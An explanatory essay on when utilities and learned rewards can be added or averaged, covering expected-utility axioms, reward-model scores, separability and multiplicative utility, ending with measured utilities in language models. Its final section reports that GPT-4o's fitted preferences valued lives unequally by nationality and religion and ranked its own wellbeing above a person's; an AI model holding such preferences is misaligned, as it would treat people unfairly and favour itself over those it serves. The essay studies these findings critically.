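# When learned utilities and rewards can be added or averaged across tasks, episodes and people

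## What does a learned utility or reward number measure?

A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, and AI developers use similar functions to train machines. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward after each step it takes. Training changes the system so that it collects more reward. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward from an episode is its return.

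A programmer can write the reward for chess by hand, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write one for a good answer to a worried parent's question, so developers estimate it from people's choices, ratings or behaviour. The result is called a learned utility or learned reward. Chatbots are a familiar example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network, called the reward model, to give each answer a single score that predicts those comparisons. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

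Developers then add rewards over time steps, average returns over episodes and tasks, and fit one score to many people's judgements. Welfare economists, who study how well off whole societies are, have been adding utilities across people and years for much longer. Adding makes sense for weights but not for house numbers. Whether it makes sense for utilities depends on how someone obtained them.

### From preferences to numbers

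The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Any three numbers that increase from Amsterdam to Bangkok to Cardiff represent this ranking, such as 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 500. Such a utility function is ordinal, which means that it represents only the order of the outcomes.

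Ordinal utilities only rank outcomes, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one fair coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and another to outcomes with utilities 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second toss looks better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed asking about lotteries, which give various outcomes with stated probabilities. The answers show how far apart the holidays are in a person's preferences. Suppose someone finds Bangkok for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on that person's utility scale. If Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at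 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

This procedure works only if a person's preferences between lotteries hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern spelled out what that takes in four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
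- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is better.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates independence with a choice between two gambles on the same coin. Both give chocolate on tails, but one gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana. Anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first gamble, however the coin is weighted.

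By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives numbers that represent the same preferences. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff were 5, Bangkok would be 4, and the traveller's preferences would be unchanged.

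The axioms can be disputed. Completeness requires people to be able to rank any two outcomes, but it is not obvious that everyone can rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais raised a famous problem for independence. Many people would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. If a 66% chance of $2,400 is replaced with a 66% chance of nothing on both sides, the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the larger prize. Switching violates independence because both options changed in the same way, so no utility function makes these people expected-utility maximisers.

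Expected utility is a sum over possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and only one of those outcomes will happen. Even for someone who obeys all four axioms, the theorem doesn't justify adding the utilities of things that happen together. For example, a person can value two dollars at less than twice the value of one dollar without violating any axiom.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

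The psychologist S. S. Stevens used a general method to decide which arithmetic is appropriate for a set of numbers. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) recounts, he classified scales by the changes that turn one legitimate set of numbers into another, and argued for using only statistics that remain valid after such changes. For example, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units, so a conclusion about length should not depend on which is used. The table gives the three scales that matter for utilities, with examples from a version of Stevens's list in *Frequently Asked Questions About Level of Measurement*.

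| Scale | Changes that make no difference | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Ranks |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Ratios of differences, comparisons of averages |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length, temperature in Kelvin | Ratios, comparisons of totals |

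Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is on an interval scale. Somebody has to pick its unit and zero, because the preferences don't determine them. Calling Cardiff "twice as good" as some other place is therefore meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. But the step in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on every version of the traveller's scale.

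### Learning the numbers from choices

Developers usually show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better; they seldom offer them lotteries. To turn choices between answers into numbers, developers need an assumption about how annotators choose, usually a random utility model. In this model, each answer has a fixed underlying score, each judgment adds random noise, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another is an increasing function of the difference between their scores.

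The shape of that function depends on the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the model is called Thurstonian. Khakieconomics' *A simple model of choice* (2019) gives an example in which two goods have average utilities of 3 and 1, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and the one with the higher average is chosen 92% of the time. A slightly different noise distribution, the Gumbel, gives the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard for reward models. In this model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. For the same gap of 2, the probability is 88%. Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

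Multiplying all the utilities and the noise by ten leaves every choice the same, so choice data can't determine the unit of these scores. *Multiple Choice*, an econometrics text, makes this point for choice models generally and explains that the analyst sets the scale by convention, typically by fixing the size of the noise. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of one point means that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

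So a score gap measures how reliably people choose one thing over another. It also measures how much better they find it only if they choose less consistently when less is at stake. That assumption is often true but sometimes badly wrong. If two answers differ by one spelling mistake, nearly everybody picks the clean one, so the gap is huge even though hardly anyone cares much. If two answers give opposite advice on whether to leave a marriage and the judges split evenly, the gap is zero, however strongly each of them feels. The traveller's scale got its unit from willingness to take risks, and a unit derived from noise in people's choices need not match it.

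Without any noise, comparisons of outcomes would yield only a ranking. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how much this can matter. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives an even chance of a win or of −10. A judge who always picks the better outcome will rank the win above safety and safety above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The ranking therefore can't be used to decide whether to take the gamble, which is worth taking at 11 but not at 9.

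Sometimes no scores fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a paper on what human comparisons can reveal, has an exact test. <br>

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds of the choices sum to zero around every cycle of options. For example, if people choose A over B three times to one, and B over C three times to one, exact scores exist only if they choose A over C nine times to one. If they choose A over C only six times in ten, the fitted scores are a compromise and can reverse the ranking that people would give on reflection. Choices that meet the condition don't necessarily reflect considered judgement either, because a consistent preference for familiar formats also fits the model and becomes part of the scores.

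Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour, instead of using stated comparisons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that both this method and RLHF assume people approximately maximise a sum of rewards over time. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β ranges from zero, for random behaviour, to infinity, for flawless behaviour. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the unit is a convention here too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that people's errors, such as loss aversion and framing effects, are systematic, so a model that treats them as random noise will be wrong about what people want.

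*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains that how much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Any reward that produces the right driving is enough to make a machine imitate a driver, but someone who wants to know what the driver values, perhaps to add it to what other people value, needs the correct reward.

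### A free constant for every prompt

Reward models have a further gap of this kind, because their training comparisons can determine how answers to one prompt score relative to each other, but not the general level of that prompt's scores. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. This holds for every prompt, even if a different constant is added for each.

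Adding an arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt does no harm when training a chatbot, because the chatbot chooses only its answers and the constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal chatbot under the standard RLHF objective. They also note that earlier developers normalised rewards to average zero on each prompt. This convention is convenient, but taken literally it would mean that the typical answer to a hard question is as good as the typical answer to an easy one.

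Comparing scores across prompts can be misleading. Suppose two answers about cooking score 3 and 2, and two answers about tenancy law score 1 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring answers keeps the cooking answers. Adding 4 to both legal scores would not contradict any comparison people made, but the developer would then keep the legal answers.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides evidence on how arbitrary the levels are in practice. It tested six open reward models on answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of answers with the highest scores gave average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random choice. The paper then subtracted from each score the average score of other, separately generated answers to the same prompt, which changes the levels but keeps every ranking within a prompt. The average rating of the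 selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest drops came from models trained only on pairwise comparisons.

So the levels held real information that the comparisons had not determined. Presumably this is because one network scores all the prompts, and what it learns about bad answers to some prompts carries over to others, but this isn't guaranteed. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models of their own, adding each prompt's average rating as a training target raised the quality of the selected answers by 0.118 points in the larger of two sizes. But the version without that target was slightly better at ranking answers within a prompt (76.1% against 75.3% of pairs). A developer who checked only the within-prompt ranking, as common benchmarks do, would have picked the model that selected worse answers.

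### What a sum requires

Adding utilities takes a common unit, a meaningful zero whenever the number of terms varies, and separability.

Adding utilities across people requires a common unit. Suppose Ann values X at 1 and Y at 0, while Ben values X at 0 and Y at 0.6. X has the larger sum, 1 against 0.6. Doubling Ben's scale makes Y worth 1.2 to him and gives Y the larger sum, 1.2 against 1, yet he makes all the same choices as before, including every choice between lotteries. His preferences fit both scales equally well. If there is a fact about whether Ben gains more from Y than Ann does from X, which economists call an interpersonal comparison, it must depend on something besides their preferences.

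The zero point of the reward scale matters when one option has more terms than another. For example, a two-step episode with a reward of 1 per step totals 2, which beats a five-step episode with a reward of 0.3 per step, which totals 1.5. Adding 1 to every reward reverses the ranking, because the short episode then totals 4 and the long one totals 6.5. In general, adding a constant b to every reward adds nb to a sum of n terms. If both options have the same n, this doesn't change the difference between them. Otherwise, a positive constant favors the longer option and a negative constant favors the shorter one.

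Knox and colleagues describe a case where adding a constant to the reward at every step ruins the task. An agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there as quickly as possible. If the reward is shifted to +1 per step, it should avoid the goal forever. The usual model assumes that people's choices depend on the sum of rewards along each stretch, so comparisons between stretches of equal length fit both rewards equally well. In their experiments on tasks that could end early, the method failed catastrophically without a fix. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length.

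Preferences between histories of different lengths give a better way to set the zero. Bowling and colleagues show that, under the four axioms and one further condition on time, the reward for a step is unique up to a positive scale factor, so we can no longer add a constant to it. If later rewards count in full, a step has reward zero exactly when the history is as good with it as without it.

Averaging instead of adding also keeps the constant from affecting the ranking, because the constant raises every average equally. For example, a constant of 1 changes averages of 1 and 0.3 to 2 and 1.3. But averaging ignores length, so an hour of something good ranks no higher than a minute of it. Whether that's acceptable depends on the task.

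Separability means that preferences about one part of an outcome do not depend on the other parts. Preferences about gloves are not separable, because a left glove is worth a lot to someone who has the right one and almost nothing to someone who doesn't. No fixed values for the two gloves will therefore add up correctly in every case. Preferences about chatbot answers can also fail to be separable, because a clear explanation is much less useful straight after another clear explanation of the same thing. Changing the unit or zero of the scale does not fix this. Separability theorems give the exact conditions under which values can be added.

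### Parts, times and people

People use "aggregation" for at least three operations. One is adding over the parts of a single outcome, such as a job's pay, commute and colleagues. One person's preferences about the whole job can supply a common unit for these parts. But the parts may not be separable, because a long commute might matter more when the pay is bad.

Adding over times and tasks includes summing rewards over the steps of an episode, returns over many episodes, and scores over a collection of benchmarks. The choice of zero matters because episodes differ in length, and adding a constant to every step's reward changes the total more in longer episodes. Tasks often have separately built reward functions, so their units may not match either, and a game scored in thousands will dominate one that gives 1 for a win. Adding rewards over time also requires deciding whether later rewards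 should count for less than earlier ones.

The Ann and Ben problem applies fully when adding over people, because each person's choices fix the scale for that person alone. RLHF has the same problem even though it never defines a separate utility for each annotator. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. An annotator who cares a great deal about a comparison and one who barely cares each contribute one label.

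## When does the value of several outcomes together equal the sum of their separate values?

A small hospital has no backup power and could buy one or both of two generators. Suppose its manager's utility is 0 for neither, 0.6 for either one alone and 1 for both. The separate values add up to 1.2, but the pair is worth only 1, because the second generator helps only when the first one fails.

The generators are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less valuable. Complements make each other more valuable. A camper might value a tent and its waterproof cover at 0.3 each but at 1 together, because the tent alone is good only on dry nights. When substitutes are units of the same thing, economists call the effect diminishing returns. A tenth blanket adds less warmth than the first, and an extra $1,000 would matter less to most people if they already had $1 million.

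For two things A and B, values add when

U(both) + U(neither) = U(A only) + U(B only).

One person's utilities add over A and B when U(both) + U(neither) = U(A only) + U(B only). If the outcome with neither A nor B has utility 0, this reduces to U(both) = U(A only) + U(B only). The longer equation holds or fails regardless of the scale's unit and zero, because changing the unit multiplies both sides by the same number and moving the zero adds the same amount to both. So whether a person's utilities add over A and B depends only on that person's preferences, and their choices can reveal it.

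The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require the value of several outcomes together to equal the sum of their separate values. Having both generators is a separate outcome, and the axioms don't tie its utility to those of the other outcomes. The manager got the figure of 0.6 because she found one generator for certain as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of both and a 40% chance of neither. She would have obeyed the axioms just as well if she had named 30% or 50%. An expected-utility maximiser can treat things as substitutes, complements or neither.

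### When a ranking can be written as a sum

People who make complicated decisions add anyway. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a 1998 study for the US Air Force that compared 43 proposed systems by adding up scores on 134 attributes. The economist Gerard Debreu had worked out what such sums assume in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which dates from 1960. His theorem covers preferences between certain outcomes, with no gambles involved. It has three main conditions, besides a complete and transitive ranking:

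- At least three parts of the outcome matter.
- The parts vary continuously, as salary does, and so do the preferences: a tiny change in an outcome never makes it jump past clearly better ones.
- The parts are mutually preferentially independent. That is, if we take any group of parts and hold the rest fixed, the person's preferences about the group don't depend on where we fixed the rest.

Under these conditions, each part has its own value function, and the person prefers the outcome with the larger total v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ). These functions are unique except that we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a constant to each.

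Smith and Dyer illustrate independence with a doctor choosing between jobs that differ in salary, location and prestige. Suppose that at one level of prestige, she finds $100,000 in Los Angeles as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor. Independence requires her to find them equally good at every level of prestige. If she would give up more salary to live in Los Angeles when the job has little prestige, no sum of separate values for salary, location and prestige can represent her preferences.

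Trades like this also determine the numerical values. Suppose that, starting from $120,000 in Los Angeles, the doctor would want $145,000 to move to Ann Arbor. Then the raises from $100,000 to $120,000 and from $120,000 to $145,000 each offset the same move, so they get equal value. Repeating the question gives a full scale for salary. With only two parts, independence requires little more than preferring a higher salary in every city, so Debreu needed a stronger condition on trade-offs.

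The theorem guarantees that some set of numbers will add, but these may not be the numbers an analyst has measured. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life at its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times a number for how much the person consumes. Preferences about any two of these factors don't depend on the third, so independence holds, but the values add only after we take logarithms. If an analyst asks the person which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the answer will probably be 0.6. On the scale that adds, the midpoint is about 0.45, because the person would give up the same amount of lifetime to improve quality from 0.2 to 0.45 as from 0.45 to 1.

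The mistake can change the decision. With consumption fixed, this person prefers 10 years at quality 0.6 to 50 years at quality 0.2, because 0.6 × √10 is 1.90 and 0.2 × √50 is 1.41. If an analyst scores quality from 0 to 1 with 0.6 as the midpoint, scores the square root of years from 0 to 1, and adds the two scores with equal weights, the 10-year life gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and the 50-year life gets 0 + 1 = 1. The analyst therefore recommends the 50-year life, even though the person prefers the 10-year one.

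We also can't tell the generators from the tent by ranking outcomes that are certain. The manager and the camper both prefer two items to one and one to none. Assigning 0 to no items, 1 to either item alone and 2 to both fits that ranking, and those values add. Substitutes and complements differ in how much the second item adds compared with the first, so detecting them requires some information about those amounts.

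One method is to ask people directly how large an improvement is. Smith and Dyer recommend checking whether the value of improving one attribute depends on the levels of the others. In their example it does, because better health is worth more to someone with more years to live. Some economists distrust such questions on the grounds that no choice would reveal the answer. Questions about gambles avoid this problem because people do choose between gambles.

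### The coin-flip test

The manager can choose between two coin flips. In the both-or-neither flip, she gets both generators on heads and nothing on tails. In the one-or-other flip, she gets only generator A on heads and only generator B on tails. Each generator has a 50% chance of arriving in either flip, so the flips differ only in how the arrivals are correlated.

The both-or-neither flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. For the manager, the one-or-other flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, so the manager should choose it and be sure of some power. For the camper, the one-or-other flip is worth only 0.3, because half a shelter is of little use, so the camper should choose the both-or-neither flip. Someone is indifferent between the flips exactly when U(both) + U(neither) equals U(A only) + U(B only), which is the condition for adding.

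Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that an expected-utility maximiser has additive utility if and only if they are indifferent between any two gambles that give each part of the outcome, taken separately, the same probabilities. Correlation between the parts must therefore make no difference to them. If every combination of parts is possible, indifference between all such fifty-fifty gambles is sufficient.

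The proof adds one part at a time. With three parts, and the utility of having none set at 0, we treat A and B together as one item and C as the other. Indifference between the flips gives U(A, B and C) = U(A and B) + U(C). Another pair of flips gives U(A and B) = U(A) + U(B), and substituting this into the first equation gives the full sum. Fishburn published the theorem in 1965, in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, and remarked there that most procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often implicitly. The theorem doesn't need continuity, so it covers items like generators, which a hospital either has or lacks.

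Fishburn doubted that people would meet the condition when the parts are similar, such as income in each of two years. In his example, one gamble gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both years. The other gives an even chance of $5,000 then $100,000, or $100,000 then $5,000. Each year's income has the same probabilities under both gambles, but he suspected that many people would prefer the second because it guarantees $100,000 in one of the years. He thought the condition more reasonable for parts of different kinds.

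This is a stronger requirement than Debreu's. Suppose the person who multiplies quality by the square root of years also ranks gambles by the expected value of that product. A coin flip between 36 years at quality 1 and 9 years at quality 0.2 is worth (6 + 0.6) / 2 = 3.3. If the lengths are swapped, the flip is between 9 years at quality 1 and 36 years at quality 0.2, and it is worth (3 + 1.2) / 2 = 2.1. This person meets Debreu's conditions but still cares how length and quality are correlated, so adding logarithms ranks lives correctly when there is no risk but gives the wrong answer for gambles.

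The coin-flip test requires only choices, so researchers can give it to a language model as easily as to a hospital manager. Passing it once is only weak evidence that utility is additive, because the person must be indifferent for every pair of levels. A camper might be indifferent when the items are a torch and a map, but have a strong preference when they are a tent and its cover.

The test also requires all four outcomes to be possible. If two jobs start on the same morning, nobody can hold both, so we can't offer a coin flip between both jobs and neither. Fishburn shows that when some combinations are impossible, fifty-fifty gambles are not always enough, and we have to check more complicated gambles with matching probabilities.

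### Measuring the interaction

If utilities fail the test, we can often still calculate the value of a combination from the values of its parts. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who developed much of the theory of decisions with several objectives, used a condition called mutual utility independence. It requires that the person's preferences between gambles on any group of parts don't depend on where we fix the other parts. This is preferential independence extended to gambles, and it allows correlation to matter. Utility is then either additive or multiplicative, and the multiplicative form is

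1 + kU = (1 + k k₁u₁)(1 + k k₂u₂) … (1 + k kₙuₙ).

Here U is the utility of the whole outcome, from 0 when every part is at its worst to 1 when every part is at its best. Each uᵢ is the utility of one part on its own scale from 0 to 1, and kᵢ is the utility of the whole when that part is at its best and the others are at their worst. The number k measures the interaction between the parts.

To find k, set every part to its best level, so that U and all the uᵢ equal 1. For two parts this gives 1 + k = (1 + k k₁)(1 + k k₂). Multiplying out, subtracting 1 and dividing by k leaves 1 = k₁ + k₂ + k k₁k₂, so

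k = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂).

For the generators, k = (1 − 1.2) / 0.36 = −0.56. For the tent and cover, k = (1 − 0.6) / 0.09 = 4.44. If the separate values add up to 1, k is 0 and utility is additive.

| Case | Each alone | Together | k | Both-or-neither flip | One-or-other flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators (substitutes) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.56 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Values that add | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
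| Tent and cover (complements) | 0.3 | 1 | 4.44 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With two yes-or-no items, k only restates what we put in, but it becomes useful when there are more. If the hospital considers a third identical generator and we keep the scale on which two are worth 1, each generator multiplies 1 + kU by the same factor, 1 − 0.56 × 0.6, or about two thirds. Each one therefore adds two thirds as much as the one before: 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.27. We can predict the third generator's value without asking the manager about it, provided the independence condition holds. Keeney's 1974 paper *Multiplicative Utility Functions* shows that we need to check no more assumptions than there are attributes, and that each assumption involves only a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. He applied the method to a six-attribute decision about Mexico City's airport.

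Organisations that choose a set of projects to fund usually just add up the projects' utilities. *Nonadditive Multiattribute Utility Functions for Portfolio Decision Analysis* (Liesiö and Vilkkumaa, 2021) shows that, when the projects are interchangeable, this assumes the decision-maker is indifferent between a given number of complete successes for certain and an even chance of one more or one fewer. If she is instead indifferent when the chance of one more is some other probability p, whatever the number of successes, utility is multiplicative. If one success is worth 1, two are worth 2 + θ, where the interaction θ is 1/p − 2. The hospital manager's p was 0.6, which gives θ = −0.33.

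Liesiö and Vilkkumaa give a real example of public health officials choosing between programmes. A prevention programme costing £650,000 has an expected utility of 0.62. Three other projects cost the same in total and have expected utilities of 0.34, 0.22 and 0.02. These add up to 0.58, so summing favours prevention. They suggest that the officials might still prefer the three projects, because the benefits wouldn't all depend on one programme succeeding.

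Their multiplicative formula supports this plausible claim only if the projects are complements. The values here assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. With diminishing returns as steep as the manager's, the three projects together are worth 0.55, even less than the sum of their separate values, because diminishing returns reduce the value of several successes at once. The single programme is unaffected and stays at 0.62. The three projects are worth more than the single programme only when θ is above about 0.46.

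### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

Generators and tents are useful as means to something else. Philosophers have mostly argued about intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* explains as the value that something has in itself, or for its own sake. Complements and substitutes might disappear if we count only intrinsic value, because the camper wants a waterproof cover only for the sake of a dry night.

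G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such a whole an organic unity. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, gives the example of taking pleasure in an excellent activity, which might be worth more than the pleasure and the activity separately. If so, a world where one person has the pleasure and does the activity is better than the sum of the two values would suggest, and no further goal explains the difference.

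Moore held that the value of a thing "on the whole" is the sum of its parts' values plus the value it has "as a whole", which comes from their combination. By the same arithmetic, the tent and cover together are worth 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4, and the two generators are worth 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2. The third term in each sum is k k₁k₂ from the multiplicative formula.

In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked a similar assumption about what makes acts right or wrong. Moral philosophers often argue from pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In a famous pair from James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing isn't in itself worse than letting someone die.

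Kagan objects that we can infer a factor's general worth from a single pair of cases only if the factor makes the same difference wherever it appears. The difference between killing and letting die might be nil when the motive is greed and large in other circumstances. Similarly, delivering fuel to a hospital without a generator adds nothing, but it would be a mistake to conclude that fuel never matters. A waterproof cover adds 0.3 in value for a camper with no tent and 0.7 for one who has a tent, so we can't tell what the cover is worth in general by comparing one camper with and without it.

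This objection seems correct to me as a matter of logic, and it applies equally to arguments in the other direction.

A pair of cases in which killing looks worse shows that the difference matters in that pair, but not how much it matters elsewhere. Additivity is still appealing because it fits the experience of weighing opposing considerations.

### Redescribing outcomes until the values add

Defenders of additivity reply that the critics have added up the wrong things. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends an additive view, on which the overall value of anything is the sum of the values of its features. The features he counts are what he calls ultimate bearers of value, such as freedom from pain, which people want for its own sake. On this view the tent and cover are not a counterexample, because their separate values were only estimates of how much each would help with something else.

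Defending additivity in Moore's cases takes a further step. Nebel considers a happy childhood followed by a sad adulthood, which may be worse together than the two periods would suggest separately. (Whether good and bad at different times add up is a separate dispute.) The defender can count the life's decline as a third component with its own negative value, so that the three values sum to the value of the whole life.

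Any utilities for combinations of yes-or-no items can be written as a sum if we may introduce a new term for every combination. Two items need up to three terms, ten need up to 1,023, and twenty need up to more than a million. Adding is useful when we can value a few parts and then work out the value of combinations nobody has considered. We can't do that if each new combination may bring its own term, because we have to value the combination first to find that term.

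The extra terms are also hard to learn. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes by trying bundles of goods. The values of the goods add, and an extension treats complementarity between two goods as one more item in the bundle. She can work out every value only if her past bundles varied enough. A camper who has always used her tent with its cover knows that the pair is worth 1. The tent and cover might each be worth 0.3, with 0.4 from complementarity, or each be worth 0.5, with nothing from complementarity. Her experience fits both equally well, but she would need to know which is right to decide whether to take the tent alone.

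More experience won't make the extra term for a decline into an ordinary part, however, because a life can't go downhill without earlier and later periods. No coin flip can therefore offer the decline by itself. *The significance of value additivity* (Brown, 2022) argues that additivity is a significant claim only where, roughly, both the wholes and the parts can exist independently. Tents and generators meet this condition. If a feature exists only as part of a combination, its separate value is whatever number makes the sum correct.

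Nebel points out that redescription, taken far enough, can lead to the view that only complete possible worlds are good or bad for a person in the most basic way. Then organic unities can't arise, but neither can sums, because no two complete worlds can both be actual. He regards this view as the extreme end of a range. The more detail we include in each bearer of value, the fewer of them we can combine.

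A more modest redescription avoids most of these drawbacks. Smith and Dyer suggest redefining the attributes so that the value of an improvement in one no longer depends on the others. The camper could treat the tent and cover as a single item called shelter, and ask whether the values of shelter and food add. She could no longer calculate the value of shelter from its parts, but shelter and food can each exist without the other, so she could use the coin-flip test to find out whether the new description is better than the old one.

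## Do the utilities measured in language models add up?

Researchers now measure utilities in language models much as economists measure them in people. They ask a model thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit a score to each outcome. (Here "prefers" describes a pattern in the model's choices, whatever its cause.) People who have these scores may want to add them up, perhaps over the tasks an AI agent does in a day or the people a policy would save. But most of the evidence is about whether the scores are consistent enough to rank outcomes, and adding scores requires more than a consistent ranking.

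### Outcomes and lotteries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices to give each outcome a utility score. The scores matched the choices of more capable language models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

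They then added lotteries to the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They scored each lottery from the model's choices and compared that score with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. The two are equal for an expected-utility maximiser. The average gap between them shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.91 between the gap and the model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The gap also shrank with capability when the model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the scores for the possible candidates.

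This is decent evidence that capable models' scores can be averaged over possible outcomes, although an error can fall without becoming negligible. It doesn't show whether the scores can be added when outcomes occur together. A lottery with equal chances of a kayak or a horse should score halfway between the two, whether getting both would be worth the sum of their scores or much less.

To find out whether a model's values for two items add, a researcher has to put "You receive a kayak and a horse" on the list of outcomes and compare its score with the scores for receiving only the kayak, only the horse, and nothing. Lotteries with both items as a prize aren't enough by themselves, because a model passes the lottery test as long as it averages correctly, whatever score it gives to "both".

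### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* is a set of exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues gave models outcomes that consisted of N units of some good, such as N lives saved in a particular country, and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

to the scores for each good. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of the quantities that get equal scores. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

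If this curve is right, the scores of separate lives don't add. Each doubling of N raises the score by the same amount, 0.69a, so going from 1 life to 2 raises it as much as going from 100 to 200. If lives added, the second step would raise it a hundred times as much as the first. A model that maximised the expected value of this score would be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and a coin flip between saving 1 and saving 100, even though the coin flip saves 50.5 people on average. GPT-4o's choices might show such steep diminishing returns. However, the score's unit comes from noise in those choices, so the curve might only mean that GPT-4o picks the larger of two numbers less reliably when their ratio is close to 1. Testing it on lotteries over numbers of lives could distinguish these explanations.

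The logarithm also makes the exchange rates very sensitive to differences in b. If two goods have the same slope a, the rate between them is exp(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a slope of 0.5, a difference of 0.35 gives a rate of 2 to 1, and a difference of 1.15 gives 10 to 1. One rate in the comparison of individuals' wellbeing is 6.4 × 10²¹. The quantities plotted for that comparison run from about a tenth of a year of healthy life to about ten years, so a rate that large can only come from extending the curve far beyond the quantities in the questions.

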